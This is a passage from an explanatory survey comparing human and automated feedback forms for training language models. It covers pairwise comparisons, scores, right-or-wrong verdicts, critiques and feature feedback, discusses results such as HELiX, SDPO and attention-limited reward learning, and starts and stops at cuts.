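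Five evaluators gave over 25,000 such answers and said that naming an amount added about 6% to 10% to the time per comparison. No money changed hands. Whitfill and Slocum compared training on these amounts with DPO in three experiments:

- In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, so evaluators could say which they preferred overall. Training on payments put more weight on the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.
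- In the second, a reward model provided exact differences in value. Training on them raised the average reward 50% more than DPO did.
- In the third, they trained a chatbot on the human answers. It produced the preferred response about as often as with DPO (51.6% against 51.1%). When they weighted responses by the stated payments, it did better (56.7% against 52.8%), but it did worse on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%).

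The first experiment is the most direct test, because people judged the models as a whole. The second probably overstates the benefit, since human evaluators can't provide exact differences. In the third, the chatbot improved on important cases but got worse on minor ones, a tradeoff the developer would want.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry model because the distribution of payments has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. That argument is weak because the model describes errors in choosing between two given answers and doesn't predict how much the differences vary from one pair to the next.

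### Why people score inconsistently

Stated payments still rely on a comparison, but an evaluator who scores one item at a time has to keep the whole scale in mind. In principle, scores should be at least as informative as comparisons, because a ranking can be computed from scores and, by the data processing inequality, no computation on the scores can add information about the target.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) that this reasoning fails for people because they don't compare two things by first scoring each one. They ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers estimated a number for every item, while others judged which item in each pair had the higher number. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted errors. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, they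 counted disagreements between workers instead.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
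| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing led to fewer errors in every task. The times are harder to interpret. Both groups saw the same items, so if each item appeared in only one pair, the workers who compared gave half as many answers. Comparing would then have been much faster per answer only for spelling mistakes and distances, and slower for taglines.

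Shah and colleagues studied when a comparison's lower noise makes up for its smaller capacity, using n answers spread evenly over d items. If scores have noise of variance σ², the smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee is dσ²/n. The error for comparisons also grows with d and shrinks with n, so which form is better depends only on the noise and the range of true values. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. However, the constants for comparisons are uncertain. In the 2014 paper, the upper bound is at least 400,000 times the lower one, so the theorem shows which form is better only when one is far noisier than the other. Shah and colleagues advise developers to try both forms on a few items with known answers.

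In a more recent experiment, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the same 15 experts to both score and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. The experts' rankings reached 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as scores, but agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalized the numbers.

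Comparisons between paintings of the same kind could not put different kinds on a common scale, just as comparisons within a prompt can't show how the stakes differ between prompts. Zhao and colleagues fixed the scale using scores on which the experts agreed closely. Two methods of turning the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by an average of 0.28 points without these expert scores and 0.16 with them. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that people agreed more and worked faster when they compared captions than when they rated them.

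The inconsistency is just as clear when people judge language model outputs. In *M-GATE* (2026), three people scored the same 300 outputs. Each pair of scorers agreed exactly on 46% to 53% of the outputs and within one point on 78% to 82%. People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of outputs on a five-point scale. When they later rated 24 of the pairs again, they gave the same rating for 16 to 19 of them, depending on the kind of similarity.

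Errors like these greatly reduce the information a score conveys. Suppose five levels of quality are equally likely, and an evaluator picks the right one 70% of the time and otherwise picks any of the other four at random. Two such evaluators would agree about half the time. The score can hold 2.3 bits but conveys only 0.84 bits about the true level. That is still more than the 0.53 bits from a comparison in which either answer is equally likely to be better and the evaluator is right 90% of the time. But this assumes random errors. If one evaluator is consistently stricter than another, averaging more of their scores won't remove the difference. Comparisons avoid this problem because strictness doesn't affect which of two answers a person prefers.

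Graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better", are a compromise between rankings and scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a statistical model that uses these grades. It predicts preference strength to within one level of the evaluator's answer about 85% of the time, but with only a few levels, a guess near the middle would often come that close. In work on image generators, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) found that training on full scores worked better than training only on which image was best. Part of that gain may come from the order of the remaining images, which training on only the best image also leaves out.

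### One number for thousands of tokens

A score conveys how good an output is overall, but not which parts made it good. This matters most in outcome-based reinforcement learning, where the system produces a complete output, called an episode, and receives a single score at the end. Language models usually learn from these scores through policy gradient methods, which work in three steps:

1. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and an evaluator or a program scores each one.
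2. The method subtracts the average score from each score. The result is the output's advantage.
3. The method works out which change to the model's parameters would make each output more likely. It makes that change in proportion to the advantage, or the opposite change if the advantage is negative.

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company derive a limit on what the model can learn this way. The direction of the change depends only on the model and its output, not on what anyone wants. All the information about the target must therefore come through the advantage, and by the data processing inequality,

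I(update; target) ≤ H(advantage)

For a score of pass or fail, that is roughly one bit per episode, no matter how long the output is.

The actual amount depends on the pass rate. If the model passes half the time, a verdict conveys up to 1 bit. If it passes once in 100 attempts, the entropy is

0.01 × log2(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log2(1/0.99) = 0.066 + 0.014 = 0.08 bits

If one attempt in 100 succeeded, a success would convey 6.6 bits, but each of the 99 failures would convey almost nothing. If a question had 100 equally likely answers, showing the model the right one would convey 6.6 bits every time, about 80 times as much as a verdict on one guess conveys on average. With the same pass rate and eight attempts per prompt, 92% of groups would contain no success, so every advantage in those groups would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

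Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, tested whether keeping the pass rate near 50% speeds up training. When most of a group's eight attempts failed, they had the model continue from the opening part of a successful attempt, and when most succeeded, from the opening part of a failed one. Two models reached about the same score on software tasks as with ordinary training, 2.01 and 1.55 times as fast. Some of that gain came from not having to generate the reused openings. The result fits the entropy calculation but could also have another explanation, because a 50% pass rate also produces the most pairs of a success and a failure, and the method learns by contrasting the two.

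One bit is very little information about a long output. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), learning to predict text provides about 3 bits per token toward the end of pretraining. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and on tasks that take a person more than an hour, perhaps less than 1 bit per million tokens. Even a score from 1 to 100 can carry at most about 6.6 bits, and a person may not be able to use that many levels consistently.

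If scores convey so little information, a model should need few adjustable parameters to learn from them. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The researchers used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits if each attempt conveys one. Training their smallest add-on, which had 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. The result matches the prediction, but it doesn't show that each attempt conveys only one bit. The researchers cite an earlier estimate that a parameter can store about 2 bits, and at that rate the add-on could have stored almost 19 bits per attempt.

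They also limit the claim to policy gradient methods. A system that learned to predict the results of its actions could learn much more from each episode, because it would use everything it observed, not just the score.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Despite this limit, reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the few bits each score provides are unusually useful. A model that imitates a worked solution has to learn every word of it, though most of the wording has nothing to do with getting the right answer. Because a score depends only on success, features that lead to success correlate with high scores over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

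If this is right, reinforcement learning should need far less storage than imitation to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, using add-ons much smaller than those Thinking Machines used. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at 76% accuracy.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
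| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The training set had 7,500 problems, and the model attempted each one four times in each of three passes, which produced 90,000 scores. Most of the improvement therefore fits into 208 bits, a tiny fraction of what the scores could have conveyed. A program checked the answers, which would have taken a person 1,500 hours at one minute each.

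The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. The imitation runs used solutions from the dataset, not the model's own successful attempts, so the model also had to learn an unfamiliar style of writing. The results also vary between models. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

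Even a small change to a model can be hard to find from scores alone. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) wanted to train a model using changes that fit into a few kilobytes. Reinforcement learning with so few parameters often gave poor results because the scores provided so little information. The researchers instead trained a larger model without that limit, then had it teach the small one token by token.

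Another experiment shows that some of the improvement doesn't come from the scores. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the language model OLMo-2 with random scores, which contain no information about which answers are correct. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after training on more selected material had begun. In each comparison, both versions learned from the same stored outputs with the same random scores. With outputs from the earlier version, the later one gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With outputs from the later version, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9.

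In one condition, accuracy in the best of the 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%. That figure overstates what random scores can do, because picking the best run requires knowing which answers were correct. The average gains don't have this problem. Mao and colleagues think random updates sometimes strengthen useful behavior that the model can already produce and that the prompt brings out. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in some runs still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%.

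The bit count therefore limits how precisely scores can specify a target, but not how much a model's performance can change. A little feedback may be enough if the model already tends toward the wanted behavior. If the model rarely does what evaluators want, the scores have to supply the missing information, and each score is less informative because few outputs pass. To measure how much human scores contributed to an improvement, a developer could train a second model on the same outputs with the scores shuffled and compare the two.

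## Critiques and corrections that say where an output went wrong

A critique or correction, unlike a score, can show which part of an output to change. A learner that knows where its first mistake is can keep everything before it and redo only the rest, which can greatly shorten the search for a correct output.

### Four kinds of feedback on one problem

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) measures this gain on a simplified reasoning problem. A solution has L steps with S options each, and only one sequence of options is correct. The learner submits a full solution, gets feedback and tries again. With five steps and ten options each, there are 100,000 possible solutions.

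If the evaluator says only whether the whole solution is right, a wrong attempt rules out just that one sequence. A solution with four correct steps gets the same verdict as one with none, so the learner can't tell whether it is getting closer and, in the worst case, has to try all 100,000 sequences.

Suppose a solution has five steps, with ten options for each. If the evaluator gives the number of the first wrong step, the learner can work on one step at a time. The answer "step 1" rules out all 10,000 solutions that begin with the option the learner tried. When the evaluator names a later step, the learner keeps the steps before it and tries other options for that step. It tries at most ten options per step, or 50 in all.

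If the evaluator also corrects the first error, the learner doesn't have to try the options. Each correction settles at least one step, so five corrections are enough. One demonstration settles all five steps.

| Feedback | General count | Count for S = 10, L = 5 | Most wrong attempts possible | Bits from the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | S^L | 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.0002 |
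| Number of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Demonstration | Constant | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |

The counts are upper bounds. A learner that reasons perfectly makes at most 45 wrong attempts when it is told the first wrong step each time, because after nine wrong options for a step, the tenth must be right. The last column assumes that all solutions are equally likely at the start. A right-or-wrong verdict conveys so little information because a random solution is wrong 99,999 times out of 100,000.

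The gap is much smaller for a learner that already gets most steps right. If each step is correct with probability 0.9, the whole solution is right 59% of the time. A verdict then conveys 0.98 bits, and the position of the first wrong step conveys 1.9 bits, only about twice as much. Locating errors therefore helps most on problems the learner almost never solves.

An evaluator could also mark every wrong step. The learner could then try a new option for every unsolved step at once, making at most nine wrong attempts. But in many real problems later steps build on earlier ones, so if step 2 is wrong, there may be no answer to whether step 4 is right.

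The counts don't include the evaluator's effort. An evaluator may only need to know the final answer to judge a whole solution. Finding the first error requires following the reasoning up to that point, and correcting it requires being able to do that step.

### Eliminating hypotheses with text

Real feedback can be any text, so Xu and colleagues describe learning from it as ruling out hypotheses. Each hypothesis is also a text, such as a description of the films a user enjoys. It has to be detailed enough to determine how good every possible output would be (its reward) and what feedback it would get. The learner sees the feedback but never the reward.

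The learner needs a hypothesis verifier to use feedback. The verifier assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each combination of output, feedback and hypothesis, and the loss is 0 if the feedback is consistent with the hypothesis. It only detects contradictions between the two, and doesn't check whether the output is correct or prove that the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner bets on heads. If the learner wins, the verifier can rule out 0. A loss alone is consistent with all three probabilities, but if the evaluator adds that the coin seems to favor tails, a verifier that can interpret the remark can rule out 0.5.

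Xu and colleagues measure how much the feedback helps with a number they call the transfer eluder dimension. An attempt is redundant if the feedback on earlier attempts already settles how good it is. The dimension is the length of the longest possible series of attempts in which none is redundant. In the five-step problem, if two attempts have the same first wrong step and the same option there, the second is redundant when the evaluator locates errors. At most ten attempts per step can avoid this, which gives the count of 50. (The exact bound is 51, because the correct solution adds one.)

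For the formal definition, let r_η(a) be the reward of attempt a if hypothesis η is true, and let ℓ(a, o, η) be the verifier's loss for feedback o. Attempt a is redundant after attempts a_1, …, a_n, with tolerance ε, if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ satisfies the following condition:

if the sum over i of (E[ℓ(a_i, o, η)] − ℓ_min(a_i)) ≤ ε², then |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

Here E is the average over the feedback that η′ would produce, and ℓ_min is the lowest average loss of any hypothesis on that feedback. The first inequality means that η fits the feedback from η′ almost as well as possible. The second means that the two hypotheses then agree on the reward of a. The older eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, uses rewards in both inequalities because it applies to learners that observe rewards.

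Xu and colleagues prove that the new dimension is no larger than the old one if the verifier can tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. By this measure, learning from such feedback is no harder than learning from rewards.

A large dimension doesn't always mean a problem is hard, however. If an evaluator names the best output and says nothing about the others, the learner can succeed on its next attempt, but the dimension can still be infinite because the rewards of the other outputs remain unknown. Xu and colleagues list finding a measure that also gives a lower limit on difficulty as an open problem.

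They also give an algorithm, HELiX, which repeats three steps:

1. Keep the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far about as well as the best one does.
2. If some output is the best choice under all of them, choose it.
3. Otherwise, choose the output with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis.

In step 3, either the output is as good as the hypothesis predicted, or the feedback gives the learner a reason to drop that hypothesis. Over T attempts, total regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, apart from a factor that depends on the number of hypotheses. The average regret per attempt therefore falls toward zero.

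### What the guarantee assumes

This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the hypothesis class contains the truth and that the learner knows how good each output would be under each hypothesis. If the right option for step 3 is not among the ten the learner considers, all ten will fail, and HELiX will choose the wrong hypothesis that the feedback contradicts least. If the learner instead misjudges rewards by up to δ, its regret can grow by an amount proportional to δ on every attempt.

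The second assumption is that the learner can interpret the feedback. Random text has an infinite dimension because it never rules anything out. Misreading the feedback can be just as harmful. If the evaluator numbers steps from 1 and the learner from 0, the learner will keep changing the wrong step.

The third assumption is that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no hypothesis fits it better than the true one. Occasional mistakes are compatible with this because they average out over many attempts, but consistent mistakes violate it. If an evaluator always overlooks a particular error in step 2, the learner will fix everything else, be told that its solution is right and stop with a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues show that if the true hypothesis can have an average loss up to Δ above the minimum, the bound on regret rises by an amount on the order of √Δ per attempt. Even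 a small bias can therefore raise the bound substantially, since √Δ is 0.1 when Δ is 0.01.

### Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues tested a version of HELiX that uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for each step. The model proposes three hypotheses and a move for each, then rates every move under every hypothesis. If one move has the top rating under all three hypotheses, HELiX plays it. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest single rating. In the baseline, the same model proposes one hypothesis and one move.

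In Battleship, the model had 20 turns to find and sink three hidden ships. After each shot, it learned whether it had hit a ship and, if so, the ship's size, and it saw an updated map. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover safe squares, and the numbers on the map showed how many mines were nearby. HELiX earned more of the hidden reward than the baseline in both games.

HELiX also used about four times as many tokens, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. But a variant without step 2 used even more tokens and did worse than the full version, which suggests that how HELiX chooses its moves also matters.

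The feedback had the same form throughout, so the games test the algorithm and not the difference between kinds of feedback. Game programs produced the feedback, which made it much more reliable than a person's remarks would be. The researchers checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals in about 96% of turns. But in one transcript the proposals included a two-cell ship, although the game's ships had three, four and five cells.

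### Naming a feature that separates two cases

A critique can also explain a mistake by naming a feature that the learner overlooked. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, study a model of this from 2018, which proceeds in rounds:

1. A new item arrives, such as a picture of an animal.
2. The learner predicts its label and points to an earlier item with that label as its explanation.
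3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that is true of the new item and false of the earlier one.

For example, the learner calls a horse a zebra and points to a zebra it saw before. The teacher replies that the animal is a horse and that, unlike the zebra, it has no stripes.

The model assumes that the items fall into m groups, each with a single label. For any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every item in one and false of every item in the other. The learner doesn't know the groups or the features that separate them, but it can learn with at most m² mistakes, however many features there are.

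The learner keeps a list of rules, each based on one earlier item. A new rule covers everything. When a rule leads to a mistake, the learner adds the condition that the feature the teacher named must be false, so after the horse, the zebra rule covers only animals with stripes. The condition excludes every item in the horse's group, so that group can never cause a mistake with this rule again. It excludes nothing in the zebra's own group. So each rule can cause at most m − 1 mistakes, one for each other group. The learner adds a new rule only when it mislabels an item that no existing rule covers, which can happen at most once per group. The learner therefore makes at most m(m − 1) + m = m² mistakes.

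With 20 groups, the limit is 400 mistakes, whether the pictures have a thousand features or a billion. Dasgupta and Sabato prove that no algorithm can, in general, guarantee fewer than on the order of m² mistakes, where m is the number of groups.

Naming a feature may also take the evaluator little extra time. Dasgupta and Sabato mention an early system in which people who labeled a document as sports also highlighted a telling word, such as "goalie". They already had to read the document to choose the label.

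*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) extends the theory beyond this model of groups. It defines a dimension equal to the smallest limit on mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee. This dimension is the largest number of consecutive rounds in which the items and the teacher's answers can force a mistake, whichever explanations the learner picks, while staying consistent with some possible teacher.

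One of their examples shows how large the saving can be. Each item has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and a single unknown feature determines the label. The learner starts out knowing only that an item with every feature is a "yes" and an item with none is a "no". Until its first mistake, it predicts "no" for every item and points to the item with no features. The teacher then names the feature that determines the label, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

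If the teacher gave only labels, the learner's mistakes could go on forever. An opponent could always choose an item with half of the remaining features, so either label would rule out only half of them. With only a million features, the opponent could still force about 20 mistakes. As with a teacher who picks examples, the information comes from the teacher's choice of one feature among many.

### When the named feature is wrong

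Teachers make mistakes, and some items don't fit simple rules. Dasgupta and Sabato give the penguin and the platypus as examples. The learner could treat each exception as its own group, but then a single exception can increase the number of groups from one to more than the number of features.

They instead give an algorithm that waits until the teacher has named a feature several times before adding it to a rule, and deletes rules that become too long. If there are k exceptions, of which at most s lead the teacher to name the same feature against the same item, the learner makes at most

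(m + k) × ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes. With ten groups and no exceptions, this is 110. With five exceptions that all lead to the same feature, it is 915. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) gives better algorithms, whose bound is on the order of m² + mk according to Bar Oz and colleagues.

For teachers in general, faulty feedback can be more damaging. Suppose a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher. If up to k rounds are faulty, the learner can restart after every d + 1 mistakes, because at least one round since it last started must have been faulty. This limits it to (k + 1)d + k mistakes. If d is 10, five faulty rounds raise the limit from 10 to 65. Bar Oz and colleagues construct a problem in which any learner's expected number of mistakes is at least 53.

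Their construction uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. Each feature the teacher names is a piece of a secret. The learner can work out the correct rule from d pieces about the same earlier item, but learns nothing from fewer. A faulty round gives the learner a mislabeled item. The pieces about that item are useless, and the learner finds this out only after making d mistakes.

With labels alone, each additional error by the teacher eventually adds only about one mistake. Labels aren't necessarily better, though, because d can be much larger without features, or even infinite. But rich feedback can lose much of its advantage if the learner builds on a wrong answer.

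### What people write when they can write anything

These theories prescribe the kind of critique, but Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people choose what kind to give in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. They paired 208 online participants in a game where one player, the learner, steered a robot to collect colored shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its color and form, and only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could send the learner any messages they liked.

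Of the 1,040 rounds, 63% included praise or criticism such as "Not a good move". In 34%, the teacher described which features were valuable, for example by saying that light-blue squares were worth a lot. The teacher said what the learner should have done, such as going to the top left, in only 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

Sumers and colleagues then trained three programs on these messages. The most successful one relied on two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher mentioned a feature without saying whether it was good, the program treated it as good, so "pink circles" counted as a recommendation. It also lowered its estimate of the value of any feature the teacher didn't mention.

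The researchers gave this program one kind of message at a time and tested it on 100 new levels. It earned 58% of the maximum score after learning from descriptions, 50% from praise and criticism, and 32% from instructions about what to do. Descriptions probably worked best because they apply to every level, whereas an instruction such as "top left" is useful on only one.

In live games with new teachers, the program averaged 43% of the maximum, close to the 44% that human learners had achieved, although the humans had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. But the game had only three colors and three shapes, all easy to name, so the program could find the relevant features with a short list of words. A person who dislikes an essay may not be able to name what bothers them.

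### Training on error messages

Language models can interpret much more varied text, and two methods from early 2026 use this ability to train on critiques. In both, programs or other models produced the feedback.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The model answers a question and gets feedback, such as an error message from running its code. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token in its answer, this time with the feedback in its context. Training moves the model toward these new probabilities, so that it learns to give better answers without the feedback.

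Each token therefore gets a value of its own:

value = log(P(token with feedback) / P(token without feedback))

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the token's value is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. If the probability stays the same, the value is zero. In one example, the model wrote code to list the numbers from 1 to n and was told not to include n. The probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range.

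Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard policy gradient method that gives every token of an output the same value. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 131 competitive programming questions from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose from 28% to 41% with GRPO and to 49% with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts.

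Besides error messages, the model saw the solution from another attempt at the same question if that attempt had passed the tests. The table shows the accuracy SDPO reached within 60 training steps when the researchers varied what the model saw.

| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Program output, such as error messages | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct solutions | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
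| Both, and the original attempt | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, SDPO didn't beat GRPO's final 41%, although the GRPO runs were somewhat longer. The model wrote the correct solutions itself, so the only outside information they added was that they had passed. Part of SDPO's advantage therefore comes from making better use of right-or-wrong verdicts. In a separate experiment on science questions and tool use, with only verdicts as feedback, SDPO averaged 70% and GRPO 67%, though SDPO did worse than GRPO in biology.

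Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token values into a single number per output to separate the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of its location. The model still did better than with GRPO, but not as well as with a separate value for each token, so both the content of the feedback and its link to particular tokens contributed.

Error messages were most useful on questions that the model almost never solved, where nearly every verdict is "wrong". For nine very hard questions, the researchers trained the model with SDPO on one question at a time and counted how often it found a solution within 2,750 attempts. On the questions that at least one method solved, SDPO succeeded in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling without training and 36% for a long conversation in which the model saw its earlier feedback.

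SDPO also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback, as Xu and colleagues' second assumption would suggest. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Training on written critiques

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies critiques in ordinary language. A model attempts a task, a critic comments on the attempt, and the model tries again. Users usually want a good answer the first time, so the goal is to improve the first attempt. Rewarding both attempts doesn't necessarily achieve that, because the model may learn to rely on the critique.

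Their first method, self-distillation, trains the model to give its revised answer immediately. It values each revised answer by subtracting the average score of the first attempts from its score. If 30% of first attempts and all revised answers are correct, each revised answer gets a value of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The usual comparison with other revised answers would give zero. The second method, feedback modeling, also trains the model to predict what the critic will write. The model can then learn from the whole text of a critique even when both attempts fail.

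Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, in place of a human critic. They also trained with GRPO, once on single attempts and once on pairs of attempts with a critique in between. The table shows first-attempt results in percent, except for LitBench, a creative writing test scored from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
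|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Both methods beat GRPO on every task. They more than doubled its accuracy on two of the puzzles but gained only a few points on mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which resembled the test questions more closely for the puzzles than for mathematics. Another baseline, Feedback Descent, uses critiques to improve text without changing the model's parameters. It barely helped with the puzzles but scored 8.3 on LitBench, better than GRPO.

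To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with only a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then worked much less well on both tasks they tried, Knights and Knaves and MATH500.

That result shows that the text carried useful information, but some of it may have come from the critic's own skill. The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner and could probably solve many problems the learner couldn't, so its critiques may have included parts of solutions. That would make them closer to corrections or demonstrations. SDPO avoids this ambiguity because the model interprets program output without help from a stronger model.

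A human critic would have the same advantage only on tasks they can do themselves. Song and colleagues argue that critiques are easier to collect than demonstrations, but they did not measure how long a person takes to write a critique. They also did not test what happens when a critic confidently points to the wrong step.

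## What a comparison conveys when the evaluator cannot see the difference

If evaluators prefer each of two answers about half the time, a Bradley–Terry model gives the answers about the same quality score. But one of them may contain a serious mistake that most evaluators don't notice, such as a false claim in a fluent text. Evaluators who miss the mistake choose almost at random, although it would matter a great deal to them if they saw it.

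### Close and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds the evaluator's attention to the model of a comparison. The log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. They are 0 for an even split and positive if A is the likelier choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference in reward. Xing assumes instead that

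log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the true reward difference, the one the evaluator would find after considering everything relevant. Attention β determines how strongly that difference influences the choice, and it can vary from pair to pair. The default bias η covers whatever favors A regardless of its merits, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format.

The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information. The more effort it takes to find a difference, the lower β is. Xing derives the formula from this theory in a special case and otherwise assumes it.

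The table shows three pairs without bias.

| Pair | True difference Δ | Attention β | Log-odds | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Close | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Hidden | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 52% |

Choices split almost evenly for both the close pair and the hidden pair, so a Bradley–Terry model assigns both the same small difference in reward. This does no harm for the close pair, where either answer is fine, but the true difference in the hidden pair is 100 times as large.

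A learner that picks the questions whose answers it can't predict would make this worse. If β is 0 and there is no bias, the evaluator's choice is a coin flip, yet the learner would keep asking about such pairs.

### Why information falls with the square of attention

Suppose the learner knows that one of two answers is better by δ, but not which one. If βδ is small, an unbiased evaluator picks the better answer with a probability of about 1/2 + βδ/4. Over n independent comparisons, the share of votes for the better answer typically varies by about 1/(2√n) through chance. The learner can detect the excess of βδ/4 only if it is at least about that large, so n must be at least about 4/(βδ)². Halving the evaluator's attention, β, therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and each comparison conveys a quarter as much information.

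Xing proves an exact lower bound. To be wrong with a probability of at most α, a learner needs

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ × tanh(βδ/2))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to x when x is small. For a 5% chance of error, the numerator is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. If βδ is 1, tanh(0.5) is 0.462 and the bound is 3.5, so the learner needs at least 4 answers. If βδ is 0.1, tanh(0.05) is 0.04996 and the bound is 324.3, so it needs at least 325.

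The number of answers actually needed is even higher. The best method here is to follow the majority, and the last column shows how many answers that takes.

| βδ | Chance of a right answer | Bits per answer | Lower bound for 5% error | Answers needed with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0018 | 325 | About 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.000018 | 32,401 | About 108,000 |

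If β is 0, no number of answers is enough.

Xing proves that a version of the limit holds for any finite set of candidate reward functions, even when the learner bases each question on earlier answers. In this version, the limit depends on the total information that evaluators attend to, not the number of answers.

A few careful comparisons can therefore convey more information than many quick ones. If an evaluator triples the time per comparison and β triples as a result, each answer conveys about nine times as much information while attention is low, so oversight bandwidth triples. Xing doesn't measure how attention depends on time. Extra time might not help at all if the evaluator lacks the expertise to recognize a flaw.

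### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

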